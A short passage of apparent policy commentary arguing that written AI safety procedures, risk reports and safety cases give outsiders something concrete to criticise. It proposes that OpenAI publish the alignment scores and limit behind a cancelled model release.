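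Defenders of these procedures can reply that a written rule at least gives outsiders something specific to criticize, whereas without one they could only dispute a company's general confidence in itself. Calvin could accuse Anthropic of dropping a commitment because Anthropic had once written it down. METR could dispute individual claims because the risk report set them out, and anyone who rejects the safety case by Clymer and colleagues can name the premise they reject.

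The reply is convincing if the procedure can produce an answer the company does not want and outsiders can see how it got there. OpenAI's cancelled release shows that its procedure can produce an unwelcome answer, but outsiders can see little of how it did so. OpenAI could publish the alignment scores of GPT-6.1 Astra, its predecessor and GPT-6.2 Astra, along with the limit it applied, without revealing anything that would help an attacker. Readers could then check whether the later model met the same limit or a looser one.
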